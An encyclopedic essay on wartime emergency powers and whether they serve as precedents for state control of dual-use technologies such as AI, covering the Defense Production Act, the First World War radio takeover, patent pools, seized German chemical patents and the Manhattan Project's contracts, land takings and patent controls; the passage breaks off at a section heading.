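# Wartime emergency powers as precedents for government control of dual-use technologies

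## What emergency powers, dual-use technologies and precedents are

Wartime emergency powers are legal authorities that let a government do in a crisis what it may not ordinarily do, such as take over a factory or forbid a scientist to publish. Since the First World War, when governments took control of radio stations, states have repeatedly used these powers to control dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. Officials and scholars now cite these episodes as precedents when they discuss whether states should control artificial intelligence (AI). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history, some of which also draw on other fields such as aviation.

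In February 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic, the company that makes the AI chatbot Claude, to open its technology to unrestricted military use or lose its government contract. According to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), defence officials also warned that they might invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Whether history supports such a step depends partly on how one defines an emergency, a precedent and an existential threat.

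### Emergency powers

An emergency power is an authority that a government may use only, or mainly, during a war or declared emergency. For example, President Woodrow Wilson declared a national emergency in water transport on 5 February 1917, two months before the United States entered the First World War. He acted under the statute that had set up the US Shipping Board. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021) identifies his proclamation as the first to activate dormant powers that Congress had already written into law. Congress ended the emergency by statute on 3 March 1921, more than two years after the fighting stopped.

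Most US emergency powers still work this way. A Senate committee counted about 470 emergency provisions in 1973, and in 1976 the National Emergencies Act required presidents to declare an emergency formally and name the statutes they intended to use. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, counts 137 statutory powers that may become available when the president declares a national emergency and 13 more that become available when Congress declares one. It considers the power to take over domestic communications among the hardest to reconcile with a free society.

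An emergency is harder to define. The Congressional Research Service lists four aspects: it is sudden and of unknown duration; it endangers life and well-being; someone has to perceive it, though the Constitution does not always specify who; and it calls for immediate action that standing rules do not provide for. Because of the fourth aspect, the Service leaves natural disasters out of its account, as the government has long-established arrangements for dealing with them.

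A president can declare an emergency that has few of these features. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) describes how Donald Trump did so in 2019 to fund a wall on the southern border. Unlawful crossings were close to a 40-year low, Congress had repeatedly refused the funds, and Trump said "I didn't need to do this". Congress tried to end the emergency but failed. A declaration is therefore rather poor evidence of a grave threat, though it is good evidence that a president wanted to use a power.

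The DPA is a borderline case under this definition. President Harry Truman signed it during the Korean War, but a president can use its main compulsory powers today without any declaration. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president need only deem their use "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" and find that the material in question is scarce and critical. A pending House bill would also require a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026.

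Like emergency powers, the DPA does have a sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two recent lapses, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. The next expiry date was 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) contained a clause that moved it to 11 December, and GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that in September the president signed the stopgap funding law that runs to that date.

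In *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that a tool for wartime mobilisation has become a general-purpose instrument of presidential economic intervention. Joe Biden's use of the Korean War-era act to speed up baby formula production in 2022 gives him some support. Supporters could reply that a shortage of infant food is also an emergency, though not a military one. Either way, a power's wartime origin is a poor guide to when a government will use it seventy years later.

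### Dual-use technologies

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. For example, the same type of centrifuge can enrich uranium for power station fuel or, if the operator enriches it much further, for a bomb.

Some writers use "dual-use" more widely. Hatz calls AI dual-use because it could bring vast benefits and great harm. That description would also fit many drugs and pesticides. The narrower sense is more useful for wartime law, because military use is what brings a civilian firm within reach of defence powers.

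Controlling such a technology for military reasons also restricts people who have no military purpose, though how much it restricts them varies a good deal. Several critics whom Hatz reviews point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology used across the economy. A government that restricted AI as tightly as bomb material would interfere with far more civilian activity. It would help if officials could tell military systems from civilian ones, and Hickey, in a 2024 study that Hatz covers, argues from the history of arms control that verification depends on their ability to do so. The distinction is difficult to draw with software, since the same model may serve a hospital and an army.

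### A scale of controls

The table lists six ways a government can control a technology, ranked by how much of the owner's freedom to decide each one takes away.

| Control | What the government does | What the owner still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | Requires a firm to report on its products, tests or capacity | How to run the business |
| Priority order | Requires a firm to fill government orders ahead of others | What to offer for sale, and whom to serve afterwards |
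| Export licence | Forbids sales or transfers abroad without a permit | Sales and research at home |
| Compulsory secrecy | Forbids an inventor or firm to disclose what it knows | Whatever is possible without disclosure |
| Requisition | Takes or uses private property, normally with compensation | Little, while the taking lasts |
| State monopoly | Reserves a whole field of activity or knowledge to itself | Nothing within that field |

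The DPA has covered several of these at one time or another. It lets the president order assessments of the country's industrial base, as The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* describes. Biden relied on it in a 2023 executive order that required AI companies to share safety-test results with the government. Trump repealed that order at the start of his second term. Title I of the act authorizes priority orders and the allocation of scarce goods. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, the government used the act to prioritize contracts for food, bottled water and manufactured housing.

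Title II of the original Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 also let the president requisition property. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let that title expire in 1953, along with the titles on wages and prices, labour disputes, and consumer and property loans. Title II therefore no longer gives the president authority to take property.

Subsidies and voluntary agreements fall below the bottom of the scale because nobody has to accept them, but they are common. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that during the 2026 war against Iran, the president used a section of the act that lets private firms and the government make voluntary plans together. A headline that a president has "invoked the DPA" may therefore refer to anything from a meeting of manufacturers to a binding order.

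The ranking is rough. A secrecy order on an inventor's only patent could hurt him more than having a warehouse he hardly uses requisitioned at full price. A licensing rule that lasts for decades may restrict an industry more than a three-month seizure. Officials can also try to stretch a mild power into a strong one. AP reports that the Pentagon might have used the DPA to make Anthropic supply a version of its model without the safety limits. Such an order would dictate the product's design, which goes well beyond giving the government priority over other customers.

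### Legal precedent and historical analogy

In this debate, "precedent" can mean either a legal precedent or a historical analogy. A legal precedent is a past ruling or practice that courts treat as authority for a later case. A historical analogy is a past case that someone cites as a reason to act similarly now, but it has no legal force.

Lawyers also reason by analogy, which can make precedent and analogy hard to tell apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that a court follows a precedent because the earlier and later cases are the same, and follows an analogy because they are similar. Courts use both, whereas a historical analogy in the sense used here is an argument addressed to ministers, legislators and voters, and judges don't have to answer it.

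The Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the American atomic bomb, is a strong historical analogy but a weak legal precedent. Its success suggests that a government can direct an enormous technical effort, and advocates of a government-led AI programme have taken it as their model. But it does not establish which statute, if any, would let the president commandeer a software company. The Supreme Court's ruling against Truman's 1952 seizure of the steel mills does limit later presidents, though the episode offers no model for running a technology.

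The two senses are easy to confuse. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that the threatened use of the act against Anthropic would be "without precedent under the history of the DPA". He was talking about legal practice, and meant that no government had used the act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. The claim that governments commandeered factories in the Second World War, even if true, does not answer his point about how the act has been used.

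Historical analogies can be useful even when the cases are not much alike. Hatz finds that nuclear history gives writers on AI a vocabulary for strategic rivalry and warnings about failed policies, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This fits the observation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* that analogies aid discovery. Hatz is persuasive on this point, but it does little to support the case for state control, because an analogy can bring an option to mind without showing that the option is good.

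### Survival of a state and survival of humanity

An existential threat can be a threat to the survival of a state, a political community or humanity. The Congressional Research Service ties emergency powers to dangers to "the continued existence of the nation". The philosopher Michael Walzer's "supreme emergency", a danger so close and so terrible that ordinary moral limits may be overridden, mainly concerns the survival of political communities. Much of the literature on AI and nuclear weapons concerns the survival of humanity. Hatz reports that writers often justify comparing the two by the magnitude of the possible harm, and treat nuclear history as the closest guide to technologies whose risks are global-catastrophic or existential.

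A threat to humanity's survival is also a threat to every state, because human extinction would end them all at once. Many threats to a state do not endanger humanity as a whole, since a state can end while nearly all of its people live on, as happened when Czechoslovakia split peacefully in 1993.

The remedies can also conflict, because emergency control that speeds up a national programme could be a sensible answer to a threat to the state but a bad answer to a threat to humanity. A government that fears defeat has a reason to acquire a powerful weapon before its enemy does. If the weapon endangers everyone, however, a race to build it may leave humanity worse off even though each government is acting to protect its own state. In a 2022 model of technology races that Hatz discusses, Stafford and colleagues find particular danger where the competitors are closely matched.

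### The argument from precedent

People rarely set out in full the argument that past emergencies justify control now. It has four premises:

1. In an earlier case, the state took extraordinary control of a dual-use technology.
2. The state was justified in doing so.
3. The reason it was justified was the gravity of the threat. **(The survival-only argument narrows this premise.)**
4. The present case is alike: the threat is as grave.

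The conclusion is that the state would be justified in taking comparable control now. "Comparable" means at a similar point on the scale above, so a justified priority order in one war does not support a state monopoly in the next crisis.

According to the survival-only argument, a grave threat is too low a standard for premise 3, and only a threat to survival can justify such control. This also makes premise 4 harder to establish, because a defender of control must now show that the present threat is to survival in the same sense. If a wartime government acted from fear of losing the war, but the case for controlling AI rests on fear of human extinction, then "existential" has different meanings in premises 3 and 4, and the conclusion does not follow without a further argument connecting them.

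Premise 2 often gets the least attention. The fact that a government did something, even in a war it won, does not show that it was right to do it. Courts apply a similar test to their own past decisions. *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* (Lamond 2006) says that an earlier case has no analogical weight if the court thinks it lacks a convincing rationale. Premise 2 is also hard to test because history offers no direct counterfactuals, a point Hatz takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Nobody can rerun a war without the emergency control to find out whether the control was needed.

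Even where government control was justified, the gravity of the threat may be only part of the reason. Perhaps the legislature had consented, the owners were paid fairly, or the measure was plainly temporary. Who held the technology to begin with may also matter. According to Hatz, the nuclear analogy is limited partly because the state controlled nuclear technology early on, while private industry dominates AI. If nuclear control was acceptable partly because there was hardly any private industry to displace, it would give weaker support to taking over AI companies, however grave the threat.

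### Five questions for every case

The premises cannot be judged in the abstract. Each historical case in the following sections faces the same five questions.

1. **What threat did the government claim?** The answer should say whether the danger was to a state's survival, to humanity's survival or to something less, such as the supply of a commodity.
2. **What evidence did it have?** What counts is what officials knew, or could have found out, when they acted. Later discoveries may show that they were mistaken without showing that they were unreasonable.
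3. **What power did it use?** This places the case on the scale of controls, and separates what the government did from what the law would have allowed.
4. **What was the legal basis?** Theodore Roosevelt held that a president may do whatever the nation needs unless the Constitution or the laws forbid it. His successor, William Howard Taft, held that every presidential power must trace back to a specific grant. The same act can be lawful on Roosevelt's view and unlawful on Taft's. Legal approval can also arrive late: in 1861 Abraham Lincoln enlarged the army while Congress was out of session, and Congress authorised the increase afterwards.
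5. **How did the control end?** A court may strike it down, or the legislature may repeal it or let it lapse. Some controls outlive the war that produced them and become ordinary law, at which point they are hard to defend as emergency measures.

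## 1914–1939: radio, aircraft and chemistry under First World War powers

When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, radio was a young technology used by ships, businesses and thousands of hobbyists. The government took control of nearly all of it. President Wilson needed no new law, because Congress had authorized such a takeover in 1912.

### The radio takeover

The Radio Act (U.S. Congress, 1912) required a federal licence for anyone sending radio messages between states or abroad. Under Section 2, every licence allowed the president, "in time of war or public peril or disaster", to close the station and have its equipment removed, or to let a government department use it, "upon just compensation to the owners". Owners therefore had to accept the risk of requisition in order to go on air. The Act did not define "public peril" or set a date by which control had to end,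 and its wording leaves some doubt about whether the owner of a station that was only closed could claim compensation.

The government started to control radio while the United States was still neutral. On 5 August 1914 Wilson banned radio messages that would help either side in the European war, and the Navy placed censors in private stations. According to Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963), American Marconi, the subsidiary of a British firm, passed on a British cruiser's request for supplies without showing it to the censor, and denied that the Navy had any right to censor it. A court dismissed the company's suit for lack of jurisdiction, and the Navy kept the station shut from September 1914 to January 1915. The Navy also took over and ran two large stations that communicated with Germany, at Tuckerton in New Jersey and Sayville on Long Island.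 People across the country reported secret transmitters, but investigators followed up each report and found none.

A week before the declaration of war, Daniels called private radio stations "a serious menace to our neutrality" in *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to Congress* (1917). He asked Congress to let the armed forces run every station of possible military value, and to have the government close any that might interfere and permanently buy most private stations. He wrote that authority to act on the outbreak of war was "not sufficient". On the same day he drafted *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson* (1917), a letter he later marked "Do not send". In it he called radio a "natural Government monopoly", because signals travel in all directions and only a limited number of stations can operate in one area without interfering with each other. He also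 warned of powerful stations under foreign influence, but his argument about interference would have applied equally in peacetime.

Wilson's order of 6 April 1917 was narrower. It directed the Navy to take over the stations it needed and allowed it to close the rest, "to insure the proper conduct of the war" and its successful end (U.S. State Department, *Executive Order No. 2585*, 1917). Wilson cited only the 1912 act, which would have satisfied Taft's demand for a specific grant of power. A reissued version, printed as *Executive Order Assuming Control of Radio Communication* (1918), added references to the Constitution and the declaration of war.

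The Navy took over 59 commercial stations and closed all the amateur ones (Bryant, 1919, *The United States Naval Communication Service*). The order to amateurs covered receiving as well as sending. QST (1917), the amateurs' magazine, reported that tens of thousands of them were lowering their aerials. They could not transmit again until the autumn of 1919.

Bryant's account gives a good military case for controlling the shore stations, though he was the acting head of the service he described and had reason to praise it. Naval officers assumed that German submarines could follow a ship by its radio signals, so they told merchant ships to keep radio silence except in an emergency and sent them orders from shore at fixed hours. They also feared that Germany would cut the transatlantic cables, which would have left radio as the main link with the forces in Europe.

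The case for shutting down amateur radio is weaker, particularly for amateurs who only listened. Bryant reported that officials found it very difficult to locate people who used radio unlawfully, which makes a blanket ban easier to understand. But the Navy had spent more than two years investigating rumours of secret stations without result.

### Patents first, payment later

The Navy possessed the stations but still had no right to build modern equipment, because rival firms held patents on different parts of a radio set. After a court ruling in September 1916, nobody could lawfully make the three-element vacuum tube, which amplified weak signals, unless both American Marconi and the De Forest company agreed.

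A 1910 law let patent owners sue the government for compensation if it used their inventions without a licence, and two lower courts ruled that it also protected the Navy's suppliers. According to Howeth, this protection ended in March 1918, when the Supreme Court held the suppliers liable and they threatened to stop production. That month the acting Secretary of the Navy, Franklin D. Roosevelt, wrote to De Forest and accepted certain responsibilities for patent claims on the government's behalf. In July Congress directed patent owners to sue the government rather than its suppliers for "reasonable and entire compensation".

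In effect, the government could now have any patented device made for it and settle the price afterwards. Settling the price took years. Seven firms together claimed $14.86 million, while a government board recommended about $2.87 million for all claimants. American Marconi first listed 350 infringed patents, then cut the list to four once it understood how the board worked. Congress refused to pay on the board's recommendation and left the claims to the courts. The rule, a wartime fix for naval procurement, is still law in amended form more than a century later.

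### The Navy's failed monopoly and the founding of RCA

The Navy had wanted control of commercial radio before the United States entered the war. In December 1916 Daniels backed a bill, named after Congressman Joshua Alexander, and openly said it was meant to remove private companies from ship-to-shore communication. The war interrupted the hearings. Howeth writes that officials then used "wartime necessity as a reason" to make purchases Congress had not approved. In May 1918 the Navy paid $1.6 million for the Federal Telegraph Company's stations and patents, and it later bought American Marconi's coastal stations. By December 1918 the Navy owned all but sixteen of the country's commercial shore stations, according to the New York Herald's *Navy's Control of Radio a Big Factor in War* (1918).

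After the armistice, Daniels asked Congress to make the arrangement permanent. One member of the committee, Congressman Edmonds, rebuked him for buying the stations without its consent. Republicans, who favoured private industry, had just won both houses, and on 16 January 1919 the committee unanimously tabled the bill. In July 1919 Wilson approved returning the stations to their owners, and the return took effect on 1 March 1920, almost sixteen months after the fighting stopped. The Navy kept the stations it had bought, and Congress had to pass a law to let them carry commercial messages where private service was lacking.

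After Daniels failed to get legislation, naval officers achieved part of his aim by persuasion. British Marconi wanted to buy 24 Alexanderson alternators, the best long-distance transmitters of the day, from General Electric for about $3 million. In April 1919 two officers, Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper, appealed to the company's directors not to sell. According to Howeth, the directors agreed, which left General Electric with an expensive machine and no buyer. The company responded by buying out American Marconi and founding the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in October 1919. RCA's articles required American directors and limited foreigners to 20 per cent of the voting stock, and Bullard attended its board meetings for the government.

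No emergency power compelled General Electric to do any of this. The Navy's aim of keeping radio out of British hands was also commercial and diplomatic, since Britain had been an ally in the war. The result was not what the Navy wanted, because by early 1921 RCA owned or could license more than 2,000 patents and the Navy could no longer buy modern equipment through ordinary competitive bidding.

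### Aircraft patents and secret inventions

In aviation, the threat of requisition was enough to make manufacturers share their patents. The Wright-Martin and Curtiss companies held the main aircraft patents, and other manufacturers feared lawsuits and heavy royalties. In March 1917 Congress set aside $1 million for the government to buy or condemn the patents it needed. That July the manufacturers formed an association and pooled their patents. Members paid a royalty of $200 on each aircraft, and most of the money went to Wright-Martin and Curtiss. The pool was formally voluntary, but its members knew the government could condemn the patents if they refused. It lasted until an antitrust settlement ended it in 1975.

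Congress passed the first US law for keeping inventions secret on 6 October 1917. It allowed the Commissioner of Patents to withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if disclosure might help the enemy or harm the national defence. An inventor who published anyway, or applied for a patent abroad without permission, could lose the right to a patent. One who obeyed and offered the invention to the government could claim compensation, but only from the date the government began to use it. This law comes closest to controlling knowledge itself, rather than equipment or ownership. Officials could issue orders only while the country was at war, a limit that the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 later removed.

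### German chemistry

The Trading with the Enemy Act became law on the same day. Before the war, the United States had imported most of its dyes and many of its medicines from Germany, or made them under German patents. The same chemistry was used to make explosives and poison gas, so it was a dual-use technology in the strict sense.

The act created an Alien Property Custodian to look after enemy property, and at first he could sell it only to prevent waste. In March 1918 Congress let him dispose of it as though he owned it. On 4 November 1918, a week before the armistice, Congress authorised him to seize patents as well.

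The sales therefore took place after the fighting ended. Under a plan the Custodian had directed, the Chemical Foundation was formed in February 1919 to buy the patents and license them to American firms. It paid $271,850 in all. Francis Garvan, who signed the patents over as Custodian, was also the Foundation's unpaid president. The trial court in *United States v. Chemical Foundation, Inc.* noted that nobody disputed that the price was far below what the patents had been worth to their German owners.

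In 1922, President Harding ordered a suit to undo the deal (Woolley, *United States v. Chemical Foundation*, 1925). Government lawyers alleged that manufacturers had conspired to protect a monopoly from German competition. The government lost in every court. In *United States v. Chemical Foundation, Inc* (1926), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not forbid confiscating enemy property without compensation. The Court also declined to review the reasons the president's delegate had given for a private sale, including the elimination of "hostile alien interests" from the industry.

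By April 1919 the sales were serving as industrial policy. They can still be defended as preparation for another war, because a country that makes its own dyes can convert the plants to make explosives. The former owners fared much worse than the radio companies, which got their stations back or sold them.

### Britain's general power

Parliament passed the Defence of the Realm Act on 8 August 1914, four days after Britain entered the war. The act let the government make regulations for public safety and defence while the war lasted, so Britain did not need a separate statute for each technology. Ministers used the act and its later extensions to restrict wireless sets, censor the press and direct munitions factories. Courts set some limits. In *Attorney-General v De Keyser's Royal Hotel* (1920), the House of Lords held that the government had to pay for a London hotel it had occupied, and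 could not avoid paying by claiming an older Crown right to take property without compensation.

### Powers that outlived the war

Section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act let the president regulate foreign exchange and dealings in gold, and Congress did not repeal it after the armistice. On 6 March 1933, during a run on the banks, President Franklin D. Roosevelt cited it when he closed every bank in the country. The United States had been at peace for more than a decade, and the statute was a doubtful basis for closing domestic banks. Three days later Congress approved his action and extended section 5(b) to any national emergency that a president declared. This turned a power over trade with Germany into a general economic power, which remained available in peacetime until Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) in 1977.

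The U.S. Congress also expanded the radio clause, which now allows the president to close stations after proclaiming a "threat of war" or "other national emergency", or to preserve neutrality. A separate wartime authority to take over telephone and telegraph systems lapsed, however, and a later House report called for a replacement.

Courts could in principle stop a power from drifting in this way. In 1919 distillers told the U.S. Supreme Court that the wartime ban on selling liquor had become void because the emergency was over, but the justices would not say that the emergency had ended. A similar argument succeeded in *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924). Congress had capped rents in Washington in 1919, after war work drew many workers to the city. It renewed the law twice, and in May 1922 declared that the emergency still existed. The owners of an apartment building, the Chastleton,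 asked the courts to block an order that cut its rents.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that judges owe respect to such a declaration but may not ignore "an obvious mistake". A law that depends on an emergency "may cease to operate if the emergency ceases", even if it was valid when Congress passed it. Holmes noted that the government now needed far fewer workers and that new building had perhaps eased the shortage. If a high cost of living was about all that remained of the war, that would not justify the law. He thought the emergency was over by 1924, but the order dated from 1922, so the Court sent the case back for a lower court to establish what conditions had been in 1922.

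*Chastleton* gives judges a way to end an emergency measure that the legislature keeps in force. But it concerned rents, and two years later the same Court was far more deferential to the government over German patents. This is probably because the landlords had property rights under the Fifth Amendment, while enemy owners had no constitutional protection against confiscation. An American radio company's legal position would have been closer to the landlords'. Neither ruling made the government's powers depend on a threat to national survival.

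### Was American survival at stake?

The United States probably did not face a threat to its survival in April 1917. It had serious grounds for war, since German submarines were sinking American ships and killing American citizens, and Germany had proposed an alliance to Mexico with the promise of Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. But Germany could not realistically land an army across the Atlantic, and Mexico could not conquer the south-west. Britain was in more danger, because submarine losses that spring threatened its supplies of food and fuel. An American official could reasonably have feared what a victorious Germany might do later, but that fear concerned future security, and neither Wilson's radio order nor Daniels's appeals relied on a claim that the nation might cease to exist.

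Governments have used such powers when national survival was not at stake. Wilson used one while the country was neutral, and Roosevelt used another against a banking panic. Someone who thinks governments should reserve these powers for threats to survival can reply that some of these controls were wrong. That reply is easy to accept for the sale of the German patents. It is harder to accept for the shore stations, because the Navy had a sound military reason, Congress had authorised the step in advance and the law promised compensation. Anyone who thinks that takeover was justified has accepted a lower threshold than survival, at least for a temporary requisition.

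## 1939–1945: the Manhattan Project

Physicists were the first to restrict nuclear research in the United States. In February 1940 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, held back a paper because he feared that German scientists would use such results to build an atomic bomb. Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who worked with him, later said that secrecy in the field was "started by physicists" rather than by generals, and named Szilard as the man mostly responsible. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of whether the state could classify AI research, quotes his remark. Later in 1940, although no law required anyone to cooperate, the editors of the main American journals agreed to send sensitive papers to a committee of the National Research Council, which could advise authors to delay publication.

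The most important paper they withheld was probably one about graphite. The kind of reactor they had in mind needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms. American measurements suggested that graphite would work very well. German physicists made similar measurements, got a wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Arvin Quist, whose history of classification Mark and Scher cite, thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. Other historians are more cautious, because at least one German physicist suspected that impurities had spoiled the measurement, and army officials judged pure graphite too expensive.

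Voluntary secrecy also depended on every research group agreeing to it. In 1939 Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused Szilard's request not to publish and released evidence that a chain reaction was possible. An American secrecy law would not have applied to the group either.

### The fear of a German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Leo Szilard had helped to write. They told him that a chain reaction in uranium would probably be possible soon, and that a bomb was conceivable, though much less certain. They warned that one such bomb, carried by ship, might destroy a whole port. They added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute where physicists were repeating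 American experiments. This was evidence that Germany was able to work on a bomb and perhaps interested in one, but not that it had a bomb programme.

Roosevelt replied in October and set up a committee on uranium. The committee spent $6,000 on its first purchases, a sum small enough to justify without much evidence. According to the Department of Energy (2010), Roosevelt believed the country could not risk letting Hitler alone possess such bombs.

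The case became much stronger in July 1941, when a secret committee of British physicists, code-named MAUD, finished its report. Its members wrote that they had started with more scepticism than belief. They now estimated that about 25 pounds of uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that splits most easily, would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. Britain could not afford to build the plants needed to separate the uranium while it was fighting for survival, and reluctantly let the Americans take the lead.

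In June 1942 Roosevelt approved a plan from the chemist James Conant and Vannevar Bush, who ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). The Army created the Manhattan Engineer District in August to carry it out, and General Leslie Groves took charge in September. *Making the Atomic Bomb*, an online history, dates Roosevelt's authorisation of the full project to 28 December 1942 (*The Manhattan Project*).

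By early 1943 Americans believed they were in what *Manhattan*, the Army's official history (Jones, 1985), calls "a desperate race with Germany". They knew little more about the German program than they had in 1939. The MAUD physicists had shown that a bomb was feasible, which made a German bomb seem more likely, but they had no direct knowledge of what German scientists were doing.

A German monopoly on the bomb would have threatened the survival of Britain and the Soviet Union almost immediately, and of the United States within a few years. This was a far more serious claim than any Wilson's government had made in 1917. Nobody argued that a German bomb would end humanity. The one danger to humanity that the physicist Edward Teller and his colleagues examined came from the weapon they meant to build themselves. In 1942 Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might ignite the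 atmosphere, and his colleagues calculated that it would not.

### Contracts and the First War Powers Act

Groves commissioned an internal history of the project in late 1944, according to *Manhattan District History*, a page on the Energy Department's OSTI site. The history is a good source for dates and legal authorities but less reliable on complaints, since the District was describing its own conduct.

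The government started with research contracts, which did not compel anyone to do research. The National Defense Research Committee, which the OSRD later absorbed, signed them with universities and companies from June 1940. Gross and Sampat (2022) note that fission was one of dozens of programmes the OSRD managed, although people who want to copy the wartime model often cite the Manhattan Project rather than the OSRD.

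The First War Powers Act, which Roosevelt signed on 18 December 1941, made contracting much faster. It let him exempt agencies from the ordinary rules on government contracts, including competitive bidding, until six months after the war. He used this power in Executive Order 9001. Advertising for bids would have been impractical for the plutonium factory that Groves had to build.

This authority was delegated carelessly. In 1944 Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, was about to sign a large contract with the chemical company DuPont when it emerged that he had only a low signing limit. His predecessor had received wider authority orally. On 17 April 1944 the Under Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, gave Groves the authority in writing and backdated it to 1 September 1942. Congress had granted the power, so the project met Taft's demand for a specific statute, but its officers had committed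 huge sums for more than nineteen months without proper written authority.

### Priority ratings

In June 1940 Congress authorised the president to put Army and Navy orders ahead of private ones. It widened this power in later acts, including the Second War Powers Act of 27 March 1942. The War Production Board ran the system during the war. The board's ratings worked much like priority orders under Title I of the Defense Production Act today.

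The Manhattan District (1947) explains in its volume on priorities that officials kept the project's overall rating level with that of other war construction so that it would not attract attention. The rating started at AA-3 in July 1942 and reached AA-1 only in July 1944. On 26 September 1942 the Army and Navy Munitions Board gave the District a stronger power, allowing it to assign the top rating, AAA, to individual orders whenever a lower one would not do. By May 1944 the Under Secretary of War ranked the project above every other activity in the country.

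Every AAA order could delay other work, so the District tried to limit the disruption by, for example, using silver in place of scarce copper and buying second-hand machine tools. Civilian firms had fewer protections. In January 1943 the War Production Board barred glass and pottery makers from buying the uranium compounds they used as colouring. The trade was small, but this was the main case in which emergency law restricted an existing civilian use of the technology.

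### Land at Oak Ridge and Hanford

The harshest compulsory measures fell on farmers. The Army took about 58,000 acres at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the government built its uranium plants. It normally bought land by agreement but decided this would be too slow. On 6 October 1942 government lawyers filed a petition under the War Powers Act, and a federal court granted immediate possession. In notices dated 15 November, the Army asked the first owners to leave. Some residents learned of the taking from notices nailed to their fence posts, according to the Tennessee Encyclopedia.

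Tennessee's government had little say. In July 1943 an Army captain handed Governor Prentice Cooper a presidential proclamation that made the site a "total exclusion area" outside state control (Spainhour, 2016, in *A Secret City is Born*).

Landowners could withdraw most of the government's estimated price immediately and still argue for more in court. The Manhattan District (1947) defended its appraisals, but its own figures are some evidence that owners were underpaid. In the first trial, in May 1943, a jury awarded $22,000 for land that the Army had valued at $15,000. When the Justice Department had local men review the appraisals, the appraised values rose by about 15 per cent. A House subcommittee heard complaints of coercion and underpayment in August 1943 and sent the War Department ten recommendations.

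At Hanford, the plutonium production site in Washington State, the Army controlled about 428,000 acres. It bought 127,000 acres at the centre, leased 189,000 around them, and restricted owners' use of another 41,000 by agreement. The government already owned the rest. About 1,500 people lived on the site. The Secretary of War acted under the Second War Powers Act, and a judge granted possession on 23 February 1943.

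Secrecy made the taking of the land harder to challenge and to defend. Residents heard a rumour that the land was for DuPont's private benefit, and the Manhattan District acknowledged that officials could not contradict it by explaining the real purpose. In July 1943 the Army removed all the remaining owners and brought in a prison labour organisation to harvest their crops. At the end of 1946, more than a year after the war ended, 237 condemnation cases were still open.

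The government could have taken land for the Manhattan Project without wartime powers. The Department of Justice traces the government's right to take land to an 1875 Supreme Court ruling, and a 1931 statute already let it obtain title quickly by depositing its estimate of the price. The wartime law also let it take possession of the whole site at the start, before officials had described and valued each tract. That probably saved several months, but it shifted much of the burden of this haste onto the residents. The Nuclear Museum says displaced farmers and Native Americans often received too little compensation or none.

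### Control through patents

In the summer of 1942 Roosevelt ordered officials to control as much of the project as possible through patents. The Manhattan District (1946) describes how they did it. Under the usual OSRD contract, a company could keep the patent on what it invented and give the government a licence. A second type of contract let the government's contracting officer decide who owned each invention. After Roosevelt's order, officials used the second type for research on the bomb and renegotiated earlier contracts to apply the same terms retroactively. Some manufacturers could keep rights to use an invention outside atomic energy, which made the terms easier to accept.

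Secretary of War Henry Stimson said that everyone working on the project had to assign all rights in any resulting inventions to their governments (quoted in Picker, 2014). By the end of 1946, the Manhattan District had recorded about 5,600 inventions and approved 2,100 for patent applications. The historian Alex Wellerstein told the public broadcaster WVIA (2008) that the aim was a patent monopoly on "an entire brand new industry". Officials worried that scientists who owned patents might try to direct how the government used their work. They had already fought with Szilard, who wanted payment for a chain-reaction patent he had filed before the American project began.

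The government could compel inventors outside the project to keep their inventions secret. In 1917 Congress had authorized secrecy orders on patent applications only in wartime. A law of July 1940 revived the power to issue them, and the Patent Office placed more than 11,000 applications of all kinds under such orders during the war. The OSRD had a conflict of interest because it both advised on secrecy orders and filed its own patent applications. The District's lawyers kept their own staff from reading outsiders' applications so that the staff could not copy them.

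People inside the project gave up ownership by contract. A company that disliked the terms could refuse the work, although a junior scientist probably had less freedom to do so.

### The press, the workers and Congress

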